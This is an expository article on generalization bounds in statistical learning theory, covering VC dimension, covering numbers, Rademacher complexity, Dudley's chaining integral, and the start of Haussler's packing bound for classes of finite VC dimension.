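# Chaining, covering numbers and the geometry of hypothesis classes in generalization bounds

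## Why infinite hypothesis classes need a notion of distance

Statistical learning theory studies when a rule learned from examples will also work on new examples. Its central results, called generalization bounds, limit how much worse a rule can do on new data than it did on the training data. The simplest proof of such a bound adds up a failure probability for each rule, which doesn't work when there are infinitely many. Most learning algorithms do choose among infinitely many rules, such as every position of a threshold or every weight vector of a linear model. Covering numbers count rules only up to a chosen precision, and chaining combines these counts across many precisions. Both need a way to measure how far apart two rules are.

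A training sample $S=(z_1,\dots,z_n)$ consists of $n$ independent draws from an unknown distribution $D$. In classification each $z_i$ is an input $x_i$ with its label $y_i$. A hypothesis $h$ maps inputs to predictions, and the hypothesis class $H$ is the set of all functions the algorithm may output. A loss $\ell(h,z)$ scores the prediction of $h$ on one example, here between 0 (right) and 1 (wrong). The expected loss on new data and the average loss on the training data are

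$$L_D(h)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\,\ell(h,z),\qquad L_S(h)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(h,z_i),$$

and the generalization gap of $h$ is $L_D(h)-L_S(h)$.

For a single hypothesis, fixed before anyone looks at the data, the gap is easy to control, because $L_S(h)$ is an average of $n$ independent numbers whose mean is $L_D(h)$. The trouble comes from selection. An algorithm returns a hypothesis $\hat h$ because it did well on $S$, so $L_S(\hat h)$ tends to be too low. The classical way round this is uniform convergence, a guarantee that the gap is small for every hypothesis in the class at once, and therefore for whichever one the algorithm returns. If every gap is at most $\varepsilon$ in absolute value, and $\hat h$ has the lowest training loss in the class, then for any competitor $h^*$

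$$L_D(\hat h)\le L_S(\hat h)+\varepsilon\le L_S(h^*)+\varepsilon\le L_D(h^*)+2\varepsilon .$$

### Finitely many hypotheses

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent bounded variables strays from its mean. For one fixed $h$ it gives $\Pr[|L_D(h)-L_S(h)|>\varepsilon]\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The union bound is the fact that the probability of at least one of several bad events is at most the sum of their probabilities. With $M$ hypotheses, the chance that any gap exceeds $\varepsilon$ is therefore at most $2Me^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to an allowed failure probability $\delta$ and solving, we get that with probability at least $1-\delta$ every gap is at most

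$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln M+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The bound depends on the number of hypotheses only through its logarithm, so it grows slowly as the class gets larger. With 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, it is 0.023 for a thousand hypotheses and 0.030 for a million.

With infinitely many hypotheses, the right-hand side is infinite. Counting only the hypotheses a computer can represent makes it finite. A model with $k$ 32-bit parameters has at most $2^{32k}$ settings, so $\ln M$ is about $22k$, and the bound is decent for small $k$. But switching to 64-bit numbers doubles $\ln M$ while barely affecting any prediction. Sutherland (2025), in the lecture notes *Infinite H with Covering Numbers*, finds this approach unsatisfying for much the same reason, and says the analysis should somehow use the fact that similar hypotheses have similar error.

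Threshold classifiers on a line show that an infinite class can converge uniformly even when the union bound over its members is infinite. Let $h_t(x)=1$ if $x\le t$ and 0 otherwise, for every real $t$, and suppose for simplicity that the correct label is always 0. The expected loss of $h_t$ is then $F(t)$, the probability that an input is at most $t$, and its training loss is $F_n(t)$, the fraction of sample points that are at most $t$. Uniform convergence for thresholds therefore means that the empirical distribution function $F_n$ is close to $F$ everywhere. Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2026) use the same example in *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale*, and point out that the Glivenko–Cantelli theorem established in 1933 that the largest difference between $F_n$ and $F$ goes to zero as the sample grows. The union bound fails here because the bad events for nearby thresholds,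 such as $t=0.5$ and $t=0.500001$, are almost the same event, but the bound adds their probabilities as if they did not overlap.

Not every infinite class behaves this well. One that doesn't is the class of indicator functions of all open subsets of $[0,1]$, with inputs uniform on that interval. For any sample, a union of tiny intervals around the sample points contains all the data and has almost no probability, so the largest gap is close to 1 however large $n$ is. This class has the same cardinality as the class of thresholds, so some other property must account for the difference.

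### Counting labelings

On $n$ points, thresholds can produce only $n+1$ labelings, because the labeling depends only on how many points lie to the left of $t$. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, turned this counting argument into a general method. Their growth function $\Gamma(n)$ is the largest number of distinct labelings that the class can produce on $n$ points. It equals $n+1$ for thresholds and $2^n$ for open sets.

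One can't simply apply the union bound to labelings of the sample. Two hypotheses that agree on every sample point may still have different expected losses, and the list of labelings depends on the data. Vapnik and Chervonenkis got around both problems with a second, imaginary sample of $n$ fresh points, now known as a ghost sample:

1. Suppose some hypothesis has a gap larger than $\varepsilon$ on the first sample. If $n\ge 2/\varepsilon^2$, its average loss on the ghost sample lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of its expected loss with probability at least one half, and then the two sample averages differ by at least $\varepsilon/2$. So the probability of a large gap is at most twice the probability of a large difference between the two samples.
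2. That difference depends only on the $2n$ points, on which the class has at most $\Gamma(2n)$ labelings.
3. Hold the $2n$ points fixed and shuffle them at random between the two halves. For any one labeling, the halves differ by $\varepsilon/2$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-\varepsilon^2 n/8}$. The union bound now runs over a finite list.

The result is

$$\Pr\Big[\sup_{h\in H}|L_D(h)-L_S(h)|>\varepsilon\Big]\le 4\,\Gamma(2n)\,e^{-\varepsilon^2 n/8}.$$

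For thresholds, the right-hand side is $4(2n+1)e^{-\varepsilon^2n/8}$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows, and the Glivenko–Cantelli theorem follows. The constants are poor, however: with 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the bound on the gap is about 0.107, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.014 for one threshold chosen in advance.

We still need to know when $\Gamma$ grows slowly. A class shatters a set of points if it can label them in every possible way, and its VC dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set it shatters. Thresholds have VC dimension 1 because a single point can receive either label, but for two points $a<b$ no threshold labels $b$ with 1 and $a$ with 0. *Growth Functions and VC Dimension* (Sutherland, 2025) works out several other cases, including discs in the plane, which have VC dimension 3, and half-spaces in $k$ dimensions, which have VC dimension $k$ if the boundary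 must pass through the origin and $k+1$ if not.

The Sauer–Shelah lemma bounds the growth function of any class of finite VC dimension $d$:

$$\Gamma(n)\le\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{n}{i}\le\Big(\frac{en}{d}\Big)^{d}\quad\text{for } n\ge d.$$

So growth is either $2^n$ forever or polynomial past some point. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had already proved this dichotomy with a slightly larger exponent. The proof in Sutherland's notes uses a lemma of Pajor, which says that on a finite set $T$ of points, the number of labelings is at most the number of subsets of $T$ that the class shatters, counting the empty set. The lemma is proved by induction on the number of labelings. If there are at least two, some point $x$ receives both labels, so the class splits into the hypotheses that label $x$ with 1 and those that label it with 0. The number of labelings is the sum of the numbers for the two parts, and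 by induction each part shatters at least as many subsets as it has labelings. The whole class shatters every subset that either part shatters. If both parts shatter the same subset $U$, the whole class also shatters $U\cup\{x\}$, which neither part does, and this extra set makes up for counting $U$ twice. Since the class shatters no set larger than $d$, the number of labelings is at most the number of subsets of size $d$ or less. For thresholds these are the empty set and the $n$ single points, $n+1$ in all, so the lemma's bound is exact.

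Putting the lemma into the tail bound gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\sup_{h\in H}|L_D(h)-L_S(h)|\le\sqrt{\frac{8\,\big(d\ln(2en/d)+\ln(4/\delta)\big)}{n}},$$

which is of order $\sqrt{d\log(n/d)/n}$. Infinity is no longer a problem as long as $d$ is finite, and for yes-or-no classifiers a finite $d$ is exactly the condition for uniform convergence over all distributions. Two weaknesses remain. The count needs a finite set of labels, and a regression class with real-valued outputs will usually produce infinitely many different output vectors even on one point. It also treats all labelings as equally different. On 10,000 points, two thresholds that disagree about a single point cost as much as two that disagree about all of them.

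### Treating near neighbours as one

The other remedy starts from a distance $\rho$ between hypotheses. An $r$-cover of $H$ is a set of centres such that every hypothesis lies within distance $r$ of one of them. The covering number $N(r)$ is the size of the smallest $r$-cover, and its logarithm is the metric entropy. The packing number $\mathrm{Pack}(r)$ is the greatest number of hypotheses that lie pairwise more than $r$ apart. The two are interchangeable up to a factor of two in the radius:

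$$\mathrm{Pack}(2r)\le N(r)\le \mathrm{Pack}(r).$$

The right inequality holds because a largest possible set of hypotheses pairwise more than $r$ apart is already an $r$-cover. If some hypothesis were more than $r$ from all of them, adding it would give a larger set. The left inequality holds because two hypotheses in the same ball of radius $r$ are at most $2r$ apart. Each ball of a cover therefore contains at most one hypothesis from a packing whose members are pairwise more than $2r$ apart, so the cover needs at least as many balls as there are hypotheses in the packing. In practice, people often bound covering numbers from above by bounding the size of packings.

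For thresholds with inputs uniform on $[0,1]$, a natural distance between $h_s$ and $h_t$ is the probability that they disagree, $|s-t|$. With $r=0.1$, five centres (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9) are enough to put every threshold within $r$ of a centre. At most ten thresholds can be pairwise more than $r$ apart, and at most five can be pairwise more than $2r$ apart. The packing number at $2r$ is therefore at most the covering number at $r$, which is at most the packing number at $r$ ($5\le5\le10$).

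Comparing volumes bounds the covering and packing numbers of a ball of radius $R$ in $k$-dimensional space. The balls of an $r$-cover must together have at least the volume of the big ball, so $N(r)\ge(R/r)^k$. Balls of radius $r/2$ around the points of a packing are disjoint and fit inside a ball of radius $R+r/2$, so $\mathrm{Pack}(r)\le(2R/r+1)^k\le(3R/r)^k$ for $r\le R$. Metric entropy therefore grows like $k\log(1/r)$, which is linear in the dimension but only logarithmic in $1/r$.

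Now suppose that hypotheses within distance $r$ of each other have losses within $r$ of each other on every example. Replacing $h$ by its nearest centre then changes $L_D$ by at most $r$ and $L_S$ by at most $r$, and the finite-class bound applies to the centres. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\sup_{h\in H}|L_D(h)-L_S(h)|\le 2r+\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(r)+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

Kakade, in *Uniform and Empirical Covering Numbers*, proves a bound of this form with the radius left free, so that one can take the best $r$. A small radius makes the first term small and the second large. Going much below $1/\sqrt n$ is pointless, since the second term is at least that big anyway. Sutherland carries this out for logistic regression with $k$ weights, where the weight vector has length at most $B$ and the inputs have length at most $C$. With $r$ of order $B/\sqrt n$ in weight space, every gap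 is at most

$$\frac{BC}{\sqrt{2n}}\left(1+\sqrt{\ln\tfrac1\delta+\tfrac k2\ln(72n)}\right),$$

again with probability at least $1-\delta$. The order is $BC\sqrt{k\log n/n}$, much like the VC bound with parameters in place of $d$, but this time for a real-valued loss.

Thresholds don't satisfy the assumption. Two of them may disagree with probability only 0.01, yet on the inputs where they disagree their losses differ by 1, so closeness under $D$ controls $L_D$ and leaves $L_S$ free. Here the ordering of the line helps. Choose 99 grid thresholds that cut the distribution into 100 cells of probability 0.01. If $t$ lies between neighbouring grid points $l<u$, then

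$$F(t)-F_n(t)\le F(u)-F_n(l)= F(l)-F_n(l)+0.01,$$

and the same trick works in the other direction. At 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$ the largest gap is at most about 0.030, far better than 0.107. But the order is still $\sqrt{\log n/n}$, and most classes have no such ordering to exploit.

### Random signs and distances on the sample

A more general fix is to measure distance on the sample itself. There are two natural choices for real-valued functions $f$ and $g$:

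$$\rho_D(f,g)=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\,(f(z)-g(z))^2},\qquad \rho_S(f,g)=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (f(z_i)-g(z_i))^2}.$$

The population distance $\rho_D$ is fixed but unknown, while the sample distance $\rho_S$ can be computed but varies with the random sample. A bound that uses $\rho_S$ therefore has to hold for every sample or on average over samples. For two 0/1-valued functions, $\rho_D^2$ is the probability that they disagree, and $\rho_S^2$ is the fraction of sample points on which they disagree.

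Symmetrization is the step that makes the sample distance sufficient. Sutherland (2025), in *Rademacher Complexity*, derives it from the ghost sample $S'$. Since $L_D(h)$ is the average of $L_{S'}(h)$ over ghost samples, the expected largest gap is at most the expected largest value of $L_{S'}(h)-L_S(h)$. Swapping $z_i$ with $z_i'$ doesn't change the joint distribution, so one may multiply the $i$-th difference by a random sign $\sigma_i=\pm1$ without changing the expectation. Splitting the sum in two then gives

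$$\mathbb{E}\sup_{h\in H}\big(L_D(h)-L_S(h)\big)\le 2\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Rad}(V_S),\qquad \mathrm{Rad}(V)=\mathbb{E}_\sigma\sup_{v\in V}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_iv_i,$$

where $V_S$ is the set of vectors $(\ell(h,z_1),\dots,\ell(h,z_n))$ for $h$ in $H$. The quantity $\mathrm{Rad}(V)$ is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the class can correlate with pure noise on the sample. It is 0 for a single vector and 1 for the set of all $\pm1$ vectors. A concentration inequality due to McDiarmid turns the bound on the average into one that holds with probability $1-\delta$, at a cost of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$.

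The signed sums are sub-Gaussian. A mean-zero random variable $X$ is sub-Gaussian with scale $s$ if $\mathbb{E}e^{\lambda X}\le e^{\lambda^2s^2/2}$ for every real $\lambda$, which implies $\Pr[X>u]\le e^{-u^2/(2s^2)}$ for $u>0$, a tail no heavier than a Gaussian's. For a fixed vector $v$, the sum $\frac1n\sum\sigma_iv_i$ has scale $\|v\|/\sqrt n$, where $\|v\|$ is the root mean square of the entries. The difference between the sums for $v$ and $w$ therefore has scale $\|v-w\|/\sqrt n$, where $\|v-w\|$ is the sample distance. So the sample distance between two hypotheses controls how much their signed sums are likely to differ.

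The largest of $N$ such variables, dependent or not, has expectation at most $s\sqrt{2\ln N}$. This follows from taking logarithms in $e^{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\max X_i}\le\mathbb{E}\sum_i e^{\lambda X_i}\le Ne^{\lambda^2s^2/2}$ and choosing the best $\lambda$. With the Sauer–Shelah lemma, this bounds the expected largest gap of a classifier class by $\sqrt{2d\ln(en/d)/n}$, which is the earlier rate with a better constant.

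Rademacher complexity sometimes gives a much tighter bound. For the logistic regression class above, the best weight vector points along $\sum\sigma_ix_i$, whose typical length is at most $C\sqrt n$. The expected largest gap is then at most $2BC/\sqrt n$, with no logarithm and no dependence on $k$.

For a general class of vectors with entries in $[-1,1]$, Alon and colleagues combine the finite bound with a cover in the sample distance:

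$$\mathrm{Rad}(V)\le r+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N(r)}{n}} .$$

On $n$ sample points, thresholds have a covering number of about $1/(2r^2)$. Making the first term as small as $1/\sqrt n$ therefore takes about $n/2$ centres, which is of the same order as the number of labelings, and the bound is again of order $\sqrt{\log n/n}$. The true order is $1/\sqrt n$. Ignoring the dependence on $\delta$, Alon and colleagues give the sample size for accuracy $\varepsilon$ as $d\log(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$ by the classical argument and $d/\varepsilon^2$ at the optimum. The extra logarithm comes from the second term, which allows for a full fluctuation of size $1/\sqrt n$ at every centre, although neighbouring centres differ by only about $r$ and their fluctuations by about $r/\sqrt n$. Chaining bounds each difference according to its own size, which leads to Dudley's integral over all radii. Haussler's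 theorem gives covering numbers for this integral that don't grow with $n$.

### Four things to measure

The bounds so far measure the whole class and hold for every hypothesis in it. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024) argue in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* that this can be too restrictive, since a rich class may still contain hypotheses that generalize well. Bounds can use four main kinds of measurement. The first is the size of the class, measured at every scale instead of one. The second is a probability measure on the class, which allows a smaller penalty in some regions than in others. The other two describe the algorithm and measure how much information its output reveals about the training data (mutual information) or how far the data move the distribution of its output (Wasserstein distance).

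The disagreements are partly about whether a guarantee has to hold for every hypothesis or only for the one the algorithm returns, and whether it may depend on the unknown data distribution. They are also about geometry. Bounds built on relative entropy compare the output's distribution with a reference distribution through the ratio of their densities. As Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues point out, such a bound is vacuous if the algorithm can return, however rarely, a hypothesis to which the reference gives no density, even if an almost identical hypothesis has plenty. The Wasserstein distance accounts for how close the hypotheses are, though the mathematics is harder.

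## Chaining: applying the union bound at every scale

A bound that uses one radius requires a compromise between a fine cover and a coarse one. Chaining uses a sequence of covers, beginning with a single centre and halving the radius at each step. It reaches every hypothesis through a chain of ever closer centres and applies a separate union bound to each step. The resulting bound depends on the class only through its covering numbers, so it can be applied to any algorithm that chooses from the class without analysing the algorithm.

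### From random paths to arbitrary sets

*Chaining Mutual Information and Tightening Generalization Bounds* (Asadi, Abbe and Verdú, 2018) traces chaining to Kolmogorov's work in 1934. He apparently never published it, although his criterion for a random path to be continuous is now standard course material. According to *An Introduction to Permutation Processes (version 0.5)* (2024), Kolmogorov introduced the entropy based on covering numbers in 1955 and developed it with Tikhomirov in 1959, and Lorentz coined the name "metric entropy" in 1966.

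Dudley (1967), in *The sizes of compact subsets of Hilbert space*, combined the two for Gaussian processes, which are families of random variables whose finite weighted sums are all Gaussian. Earlier results mostly dealt with variables indexed by points on a line or in ordinary space, and their proofs cut that space into halves, quarters and so on. Dudley instead defined the distance between two indices as the standard deviation of the difference between their variables. With this distance, the index set needs no structure of its own, so it can be a set of hypotheses.

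In *Regularity of gaussian processes*, Talagrand calls this a landmark paper and credits Dudley with the bound on the expected supremum, but Dudley disagreed. In *A Conversation with Dick Dudley*, an interview with Koltchinskii, Nickl and Rigollet (2019), he said his paper proved that the process is continuous when a certain integral is finite, and that Sudakov proved the bound. He had edited the Wikipedia article on "Dudley's theorem" to say so, but the bound is still named after him.

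### Why nearby hypotheses have similar gaps

Let $X_h=L_D(h)-L_S(h)$ be the generalization gap of $h$. Its mean over samples is zero. Chaining requires the difference between two gaps to be sub-Gaussian, with a scale proportional to the distance between the hypotheses:

$$\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda(X_g-X_h)}\le e^{\lambda^2\rho(g,h)^2/(2n)}\quad\text{for every real }\lambda .$$

A family of mean-zero variables with this property is a sub-Gaussian process. Most authors absorb the factor $1/\sqrt n$ into the distance. Keeping it separate prevents the covering numbers from changing with $n$.

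The gap satisfies the condition if $\rho(g,h)$ is the largest difference between the losses of $g$ and $h$ on any example. To see this, let $\Delta(z)=\ell(g,z)-\ell(h,z)$, so that

$$X_g-X_h=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\mathbb{E}\Delta-\Delta(z_i)\big).$$

Each $\Delta(z_i)$ lies in an interval of length $2\rho(g,h)$. A variable confined to an interval of length $b$ is sub-Gaussian with scale $b/2$ after its mean is subtracted (Hoeffding's lemma). Each term of the sum, including the factor $1/n$, therefore has scale $\rho(g,h)/n$. The squares of the scales add for independent variables, so the total has scale $\rho(g,h)/\sqrt n$. This holds for any data distribution. The signed sums in Rademacher complexity satisfy the same condition with the sample distance, so the argument below works for them too.

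*Statistical OT Lecture 8*, a set of course notes, contrasts this condition with a worst-case one. The two gaps differ by at most $2\rho(g,h)$, but typically by only about $\rho(g,h)/\sqrt n$. With a million examples, the worst case is about 2,000 times the typical difference. The single-radius bound for real-valued losses uses the worst case for all variation within a ball of the cover, which is the main reason the bound is loose.

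### Nets, links and the sum over scales

Suppose first that the class is finite, and choose an integer $k_0$ such that no two hypotheses are more than $2^{-k_0}$ apart. Any single hypothesis $h_0$ is then a cover at that radius. For each $k>k_0$ take a smallest cover at radius $2^{-k}$, also known as a net, and let $\pi_k(h)$ be its centre nearest to $h$, with $\pi_{k_0}(h)=h_0$. At some level $m$ the net is so fine that it can include every hypothesis, and $\pi_m(h)=h$. Then

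$$X_h=X_{h_0}+\sum_{k=k_0+1}^{m}\big(X_{\pi_k(h)}-X_{\pi_{k-1}(h)}\big),$$

because all the intermediate terms cancel. The differences in brackets are the links of the chain. Since $X_{h_0}$ has mean zero, the expected largest gap is at most the sum, over levels, of the expected largest link.

By the triangle inequality, the two ends of a link at level $k$ are at most $2^{-k}+2^{-(k-1)}=3\cdot2^{-k}$ apart. There are at most $N(2^{-k})\,N(2^{-(k-1)})\le N(2^{-k})^2$ different links at that level, one for each pair of a fine centre and a coarse centre. With $s=3\cdot2^{-k}/\sqrt n$ and $M=N(2^{-k})^2$, the earlier bound $s\sqrt{2\ln M}$ on the expected largest of $M$ sub-Gaussian variables equals $6\cdot2^{-k}\sqrt{\ln N(2^{-k})}/\sqrt n$, and summing over levels gives

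$$\mathbb{E}\sup_{h\in H}X_h\le\frac{6}{\sqrt n}\sum_{k>k_0}2^{-k}\sqrt{\ln N(2^{-k})} .$$

The sum becomes an integral because covering numbers grow as the radius shrinks. Between $2^{-k-1}$ and $2^{-k}$ the function $\sqrt{\ln N(r)}$ is at least $\sqrt{\ln N(2^{-k})}$, and the interval has half the length $2^{-k}$. Each term is therefore at most twice the integral over its interval, and

$$\mathbb{E}\sup_{h\in H}X_h\le\frac{12}{\sqrt n}\int_0^\infty\sqrt{\ln N(r)}\,dr .$$

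This is Dudley's bound, and the integral in it is called Dudley's integral. The integrand is zero at radii large enough for a single ball to cover the class, so whether the integral is finite depends only on small radii. The bound carries over to an infinite class if the gaps of some countable set of hypotheses approximate the gaps of all the others. This follows by applying the bound to larger and larger finite subsets, whose covering numbers never exceed those of the full class.

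Adding a small allowance at each level gives a bound that holds with high probability for every link at every scale at once. At level $k$, the largest link exceeds $6\cdot2^{-k}\sqrt{\ln N(2^{-k})}/\sqrt n$ by more than $3\cdot2^{-k}z/\sqrt n$ with probability at most $e^{-z^2/2}$. With $z=x+\sqrt{k-k_0}$, the failure probabilities over all levels add up to at most a constant times $e^{-x^2/2}$. The allowances also have a finite sum, because $2^{-k}$ shrinks much faster than $\sqrt{k-k_0}$ grows.

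### Lipschitz functions on an interval

Take as losses all functions $f$ from $[0,1]$ to $[0,1]$ that are 1-Lipschitz, meaning that $|f(x)-f(y)|\le|x-y|$. To build a cover at radius $r$, cut the horizontal axis into pieces of length $r/2$ and the vertical axis into pieces of length $r$. On each horizontal piece, replace $f$ by a constant, the midpoint of the vertical piece that contains the value of $f$ at the left end. The error is at most $r/2$ from rounding and $r/2$ from the movement of $f$ within the piece. From one horizontal piece to the next, $f$ moves by at most $r/2$, so the rounded value goes up one step, down one step or stays where it is. Hence

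$$N(r)\le\lceil 1/r\rceil\;3^{\lceil 2/r\rceil-1},$$

and metric entropy grows like $1/r$.

Ignoring constants, the single-radius bound is $r+\sqrt{1/(rn)}$, which is smallest at about $r=n^{-1/3}$. With $n=1{,}000{,}000$, this gives a radius of 0.01, about $e^{100}$ centres and a bound of about 0.01. A finer cover makes the bound worse. At radius 0.001 there are about $e^{1000}$ centres, and the second term alone is about 0.03.

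In the chain, the same $e^{1000}$ centres add very little to the bound. The links at that level have length about 0.001, which scales the 0.03 down to 0.00003. In general, the links at radius $r$ contribute about $r\sqrt{1/r}/\sqrt n=\sqrt{r/n}$, which is 0.001 at $r=1$, 0.0003 at $r=0.1$ and 0.0001 at $r=0.01$. Going from radius 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies the square root of the entropy by 10 but makes the links 100 times shorter, so the contribution shrinks by a factor of 10. The contributions decrease geometrically, so their sum is of the same order as the first. The chaining bound is therefore about 0.001, ten times smaller than the single-radius bound.

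No bound on the largest gap can improve on this rate. For any function $f$ that isn't constant on the data, $X_f$ fluctuates by about $1/\sqrt n$. The class also contains $1-f$, whose gap is $-X_f$, so the largest gap is at least $|X_f|$.

These figures leave out the constants, which matter a good deal here. With the constants from the proofs, the single-radius bound on the expected largest gap is about 0.025 at a million examples and the chaining bound is about 0.027. At a billion examples they are 0.0025 and 0.0008. Linking each centre to only one coarser centre reduces the number of links and lowers the constant in the chaining bound from 12 to about 8.5, which brings the bound at a million examples down to 0.019. Chaining is useful mainly because its bound shrinks faster as the sample grows, and much less because of its value at any particular sample size.

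### Stopping at a smallest scale

Dudley's integral can be infinite when covering numbers grow very fast at small radii. The remedy is to stop the chain at a smallest radius $r_0$ and use the worst-case difference for whatever remains. *Statistical OT Lecture 8* derives such a bound for the largest-loss-difference distance, up to a constant. Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, prove a version for the sample distance with explicit constants:

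$$\mathrm{Rad}(V)\le4r_0+\frac{12}{\sqrt n}\int_{r_0}^{c/2}\sqrt{\ln N(r)}\,dr,\qquad 0<r_0<\frac c2,$$

where $c$ is at least the length of every vector in $V$, measured as a root mean square. The expected largest gap is at most twice this, averaged over samples.

Their proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so they had to spell out conditions that textbooks tend to leave implicit. For example, the supremum of uncountably many random variables may not be a random variable, so they reduce it to a supremum over a countable dense subset of the class and state the conditions this requires. The chaining bound controls the supremum without absolute values. To bound the absolute gap, one can add the negative of every function to the class, which at most doubles the covering numbers. In early 2026, Zhang and colleagues released a separate, AI-assisted library of Lean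 proofs that includes Dudley's integral for sub-Gaussian processes.

The sample distance is essential for classifiers. If distance is instead measured by the largest difference in loss, any two different thresholds are at distance 1, so no finite set of centres covers the class of thresholds at a radius below 1. In the sample distance, the class has a covering number of about $1/(2r^2)$, so Dudley's integral is finite and the bound is of order $1/\sqrt n$, without the extra logarithm. Haussler's packing bound gives the same conclusion for every class of finite VC dimension.

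### Rates for larger classes

Now suppose that metric entropy grows like $r^{-p}$ for some $p>0$. *Empirical entropy, minimax regret and minimax risk* (Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tsybakov, 2013) gives $p=d/k$ for functions of $d$ variables with bounded derivatives up to order $k$. The class is therefore larger when the functions have more variables or are less smooth.

With a single radius, the bound is of order $r+r^{-p/2}/\sqrt n$. The two terms are equal when $r^{1+p/2}=n^{-1/2}$, which gives a rate of $n^{-1/(2+p)}$.

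Chaining replaces the second term by an integral:

$$r_0+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\int_{r_0}^1 r^{-p/2}\,dr .$$

For $p<2$, the integral stays finite as $r_0$ goes to zero, with limit $2/(2-p)$, and the rate is $n^{-1/2}$. At $p=2$, the integral equals $\ln(1/r_0)$, and stopping at $r_0=n^{-1/2}$ gives a rate of $n^{-1/2}\ln n$, up to a constant. For $p>2$, the integral grows like $r_0^{1-p/2}$. The two terms then have the same order at $r_0=n^{-1/p}$, so the rate is $n^{-1/p}$.

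| Entropy exponent $p$ | Single radius | Chaining | Single radius, $n=1{,}000{,}000$ | Chaining, $n=1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | $n^{-2/5}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| 1 | $n^{-1/3}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 2 | $n^{-1/4}$ | $n^{-1/2}\ln n$ | 0.032 | 0.014 |
| 4 | $n^{-1/6}$ | $n^{-1/4}$ | 0.100 | 0.032 |
| 10 | $n^{-1/12}$ | $n^{-1/10}$ | 0.316 | 0.251 |

The figures again ignore constants. The rate changes at $p=2$ because different scales dominate on either side. Links at radius $r$ contribute in proportion to $r^{1-p/2}$. Below $p=2$ these contributions shrink at finer scales, so the coarse links dominate. At $p=2$ every scale contributes equally, and the logarithm comes from the number of scales. Above $p=2$ the finest links dominate, so stopping the chain early improves the bound. For very large $p$ chaining helps little, because both rates are extremely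 slow.

A class with $k$ parameters has entropy that grows only like $k\ln(1/r)$, so it corresponds to $p$ near zero. For the logistic regression class of the previous section, chaining improves the order of the bound from $BC\sqrt{k\ln n/n}$ to $BC\sqrt{k/n}$. But at a million examples $\sqrt{\ln n}$ is only 3.7, so the constant 12 more than cancels the gain.

Rakhlin and colleagues find that the rate also changes at $p=2$ in regression with squared loss. They study the excess risk, which is how much worse the learned predictor does on new data than the best one in the class. Their procedure achieves rates of $n^{-2/(2+p)}$ for $p<2$, $n^{-1/2}\ln n$ at $p=2$ and $n^{-1/p}$ for $p>2$. The rate for $p<2$ is faster than $n^{-1/2}$, which is possible because excess risk doesn't depend on the largest gap in the whole class.

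The slow rates are partly due to the classes themselves. Lipschitz functions of $d$ variables have $p=d$, so for $d\ge3$ chaining gives $n^{-1/d}$. Let $f(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest sample point. This function is 1-Lipschitz and zero on the whole sample, but if the inputs have a bounded density, its average on new data is of order $n^{-1/d}$, so no better proof could improve the rate. In two dimensions, Ajtai, Komlós and Tusnády showed that the true order for uniformly distributed points is $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$, which is smaller than the chaining rate by a factor of $\sqrt{\ln n}$.

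### Uneven classes and particular algorithms

Sudakov proved that the expected supremum of a Gaussian process is at least a constant times the largest value of $r\sqrt{\ln N(r)}$ over all radii $r$. *Talagrand's mathematical journey to the Abel Prize 2024* (2024) compares this with Dudley's upper bound by plotting $\sqrt{\ln N(r)}$ against $r$. Dudley's bound is the area under the curve, and Sudakov's is the area of the largest rectangle that fits under it. When the contributions of successive scales fall off geometrically, the two areas are comparable and Dudley's bound is right up to a constant. When many scales contribute equally, as at $p=2$, the bounds differ by a factor of roughly the number of scales.

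Fernique showed that the upper bound is tight up to a constant factor for stationary Gaussian processes, in which any index can be carried to any other by a distance-preserving map of the index set. All balls of a given radius therefore look the same, so one covering number per scale describes the whole index set well. The constant may be large, and *Simple and Sharp Generalization Bounds via Lifting* (Liu, 2025) cites an explicit estimate of 432.

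Most hypothesis classes are uneven, and a class may have many well-separated hypotheses in one region and another region that a few balls can cover. The covering number counts the balls in both regions, so the bound on every chain depends on the total, even if the chain never leaves the sparse region. Talagrand points out that covering numbers can therefore give too much weight to thin parts of the set. For some Gaussian processes, Dudley's integral is infinite even though the expected supremum is finite. Generic chaining addresses this by letting the fineness of approximation vary from point to point.

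Like all uniform bounds, Dudley's bound also does not depend on the learning algorithm. An algorithm that returns the same hypothesis whatever the data has an expected gap of zero, but its chaining bound is as large as that of an algorithm that picks the hypothesis that overfits most. Asadi and colleagues give a less extreme example, in which the algorithm nearly always selects one of the first $\ln M$ of $M$ standard Gaussian variables. If $M$ is a million, that is about 14 variables. The expected maximum of 14 such variables is at most 2.3, while the bound for all million is 5.3.

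## Haussler's packing bound for classes of finite VC dimension

The covering numbers of thresholds in the sample distance do not grow with the number of sample points. A theorem David Haussler published in 1995 extends this to every class of finite VC dimension.

On $n$ sample points, each classifier becomes a vector of $n$ zeros and ones, and the class becomes a set $V\subseteq\{0,1\}^n$. Suppose that $V$ has VC dimension $d$ and that any two of its vectors differ in at least $k$ places. Then

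$$|V|\le e(d+1)\left(\frac{2e(n+1)}{k+2d+2}\right)^d\le e(d+1)\left(\frac{2e}{\alpha}\right)^d,\qquad \alpha=\frac kn .$$

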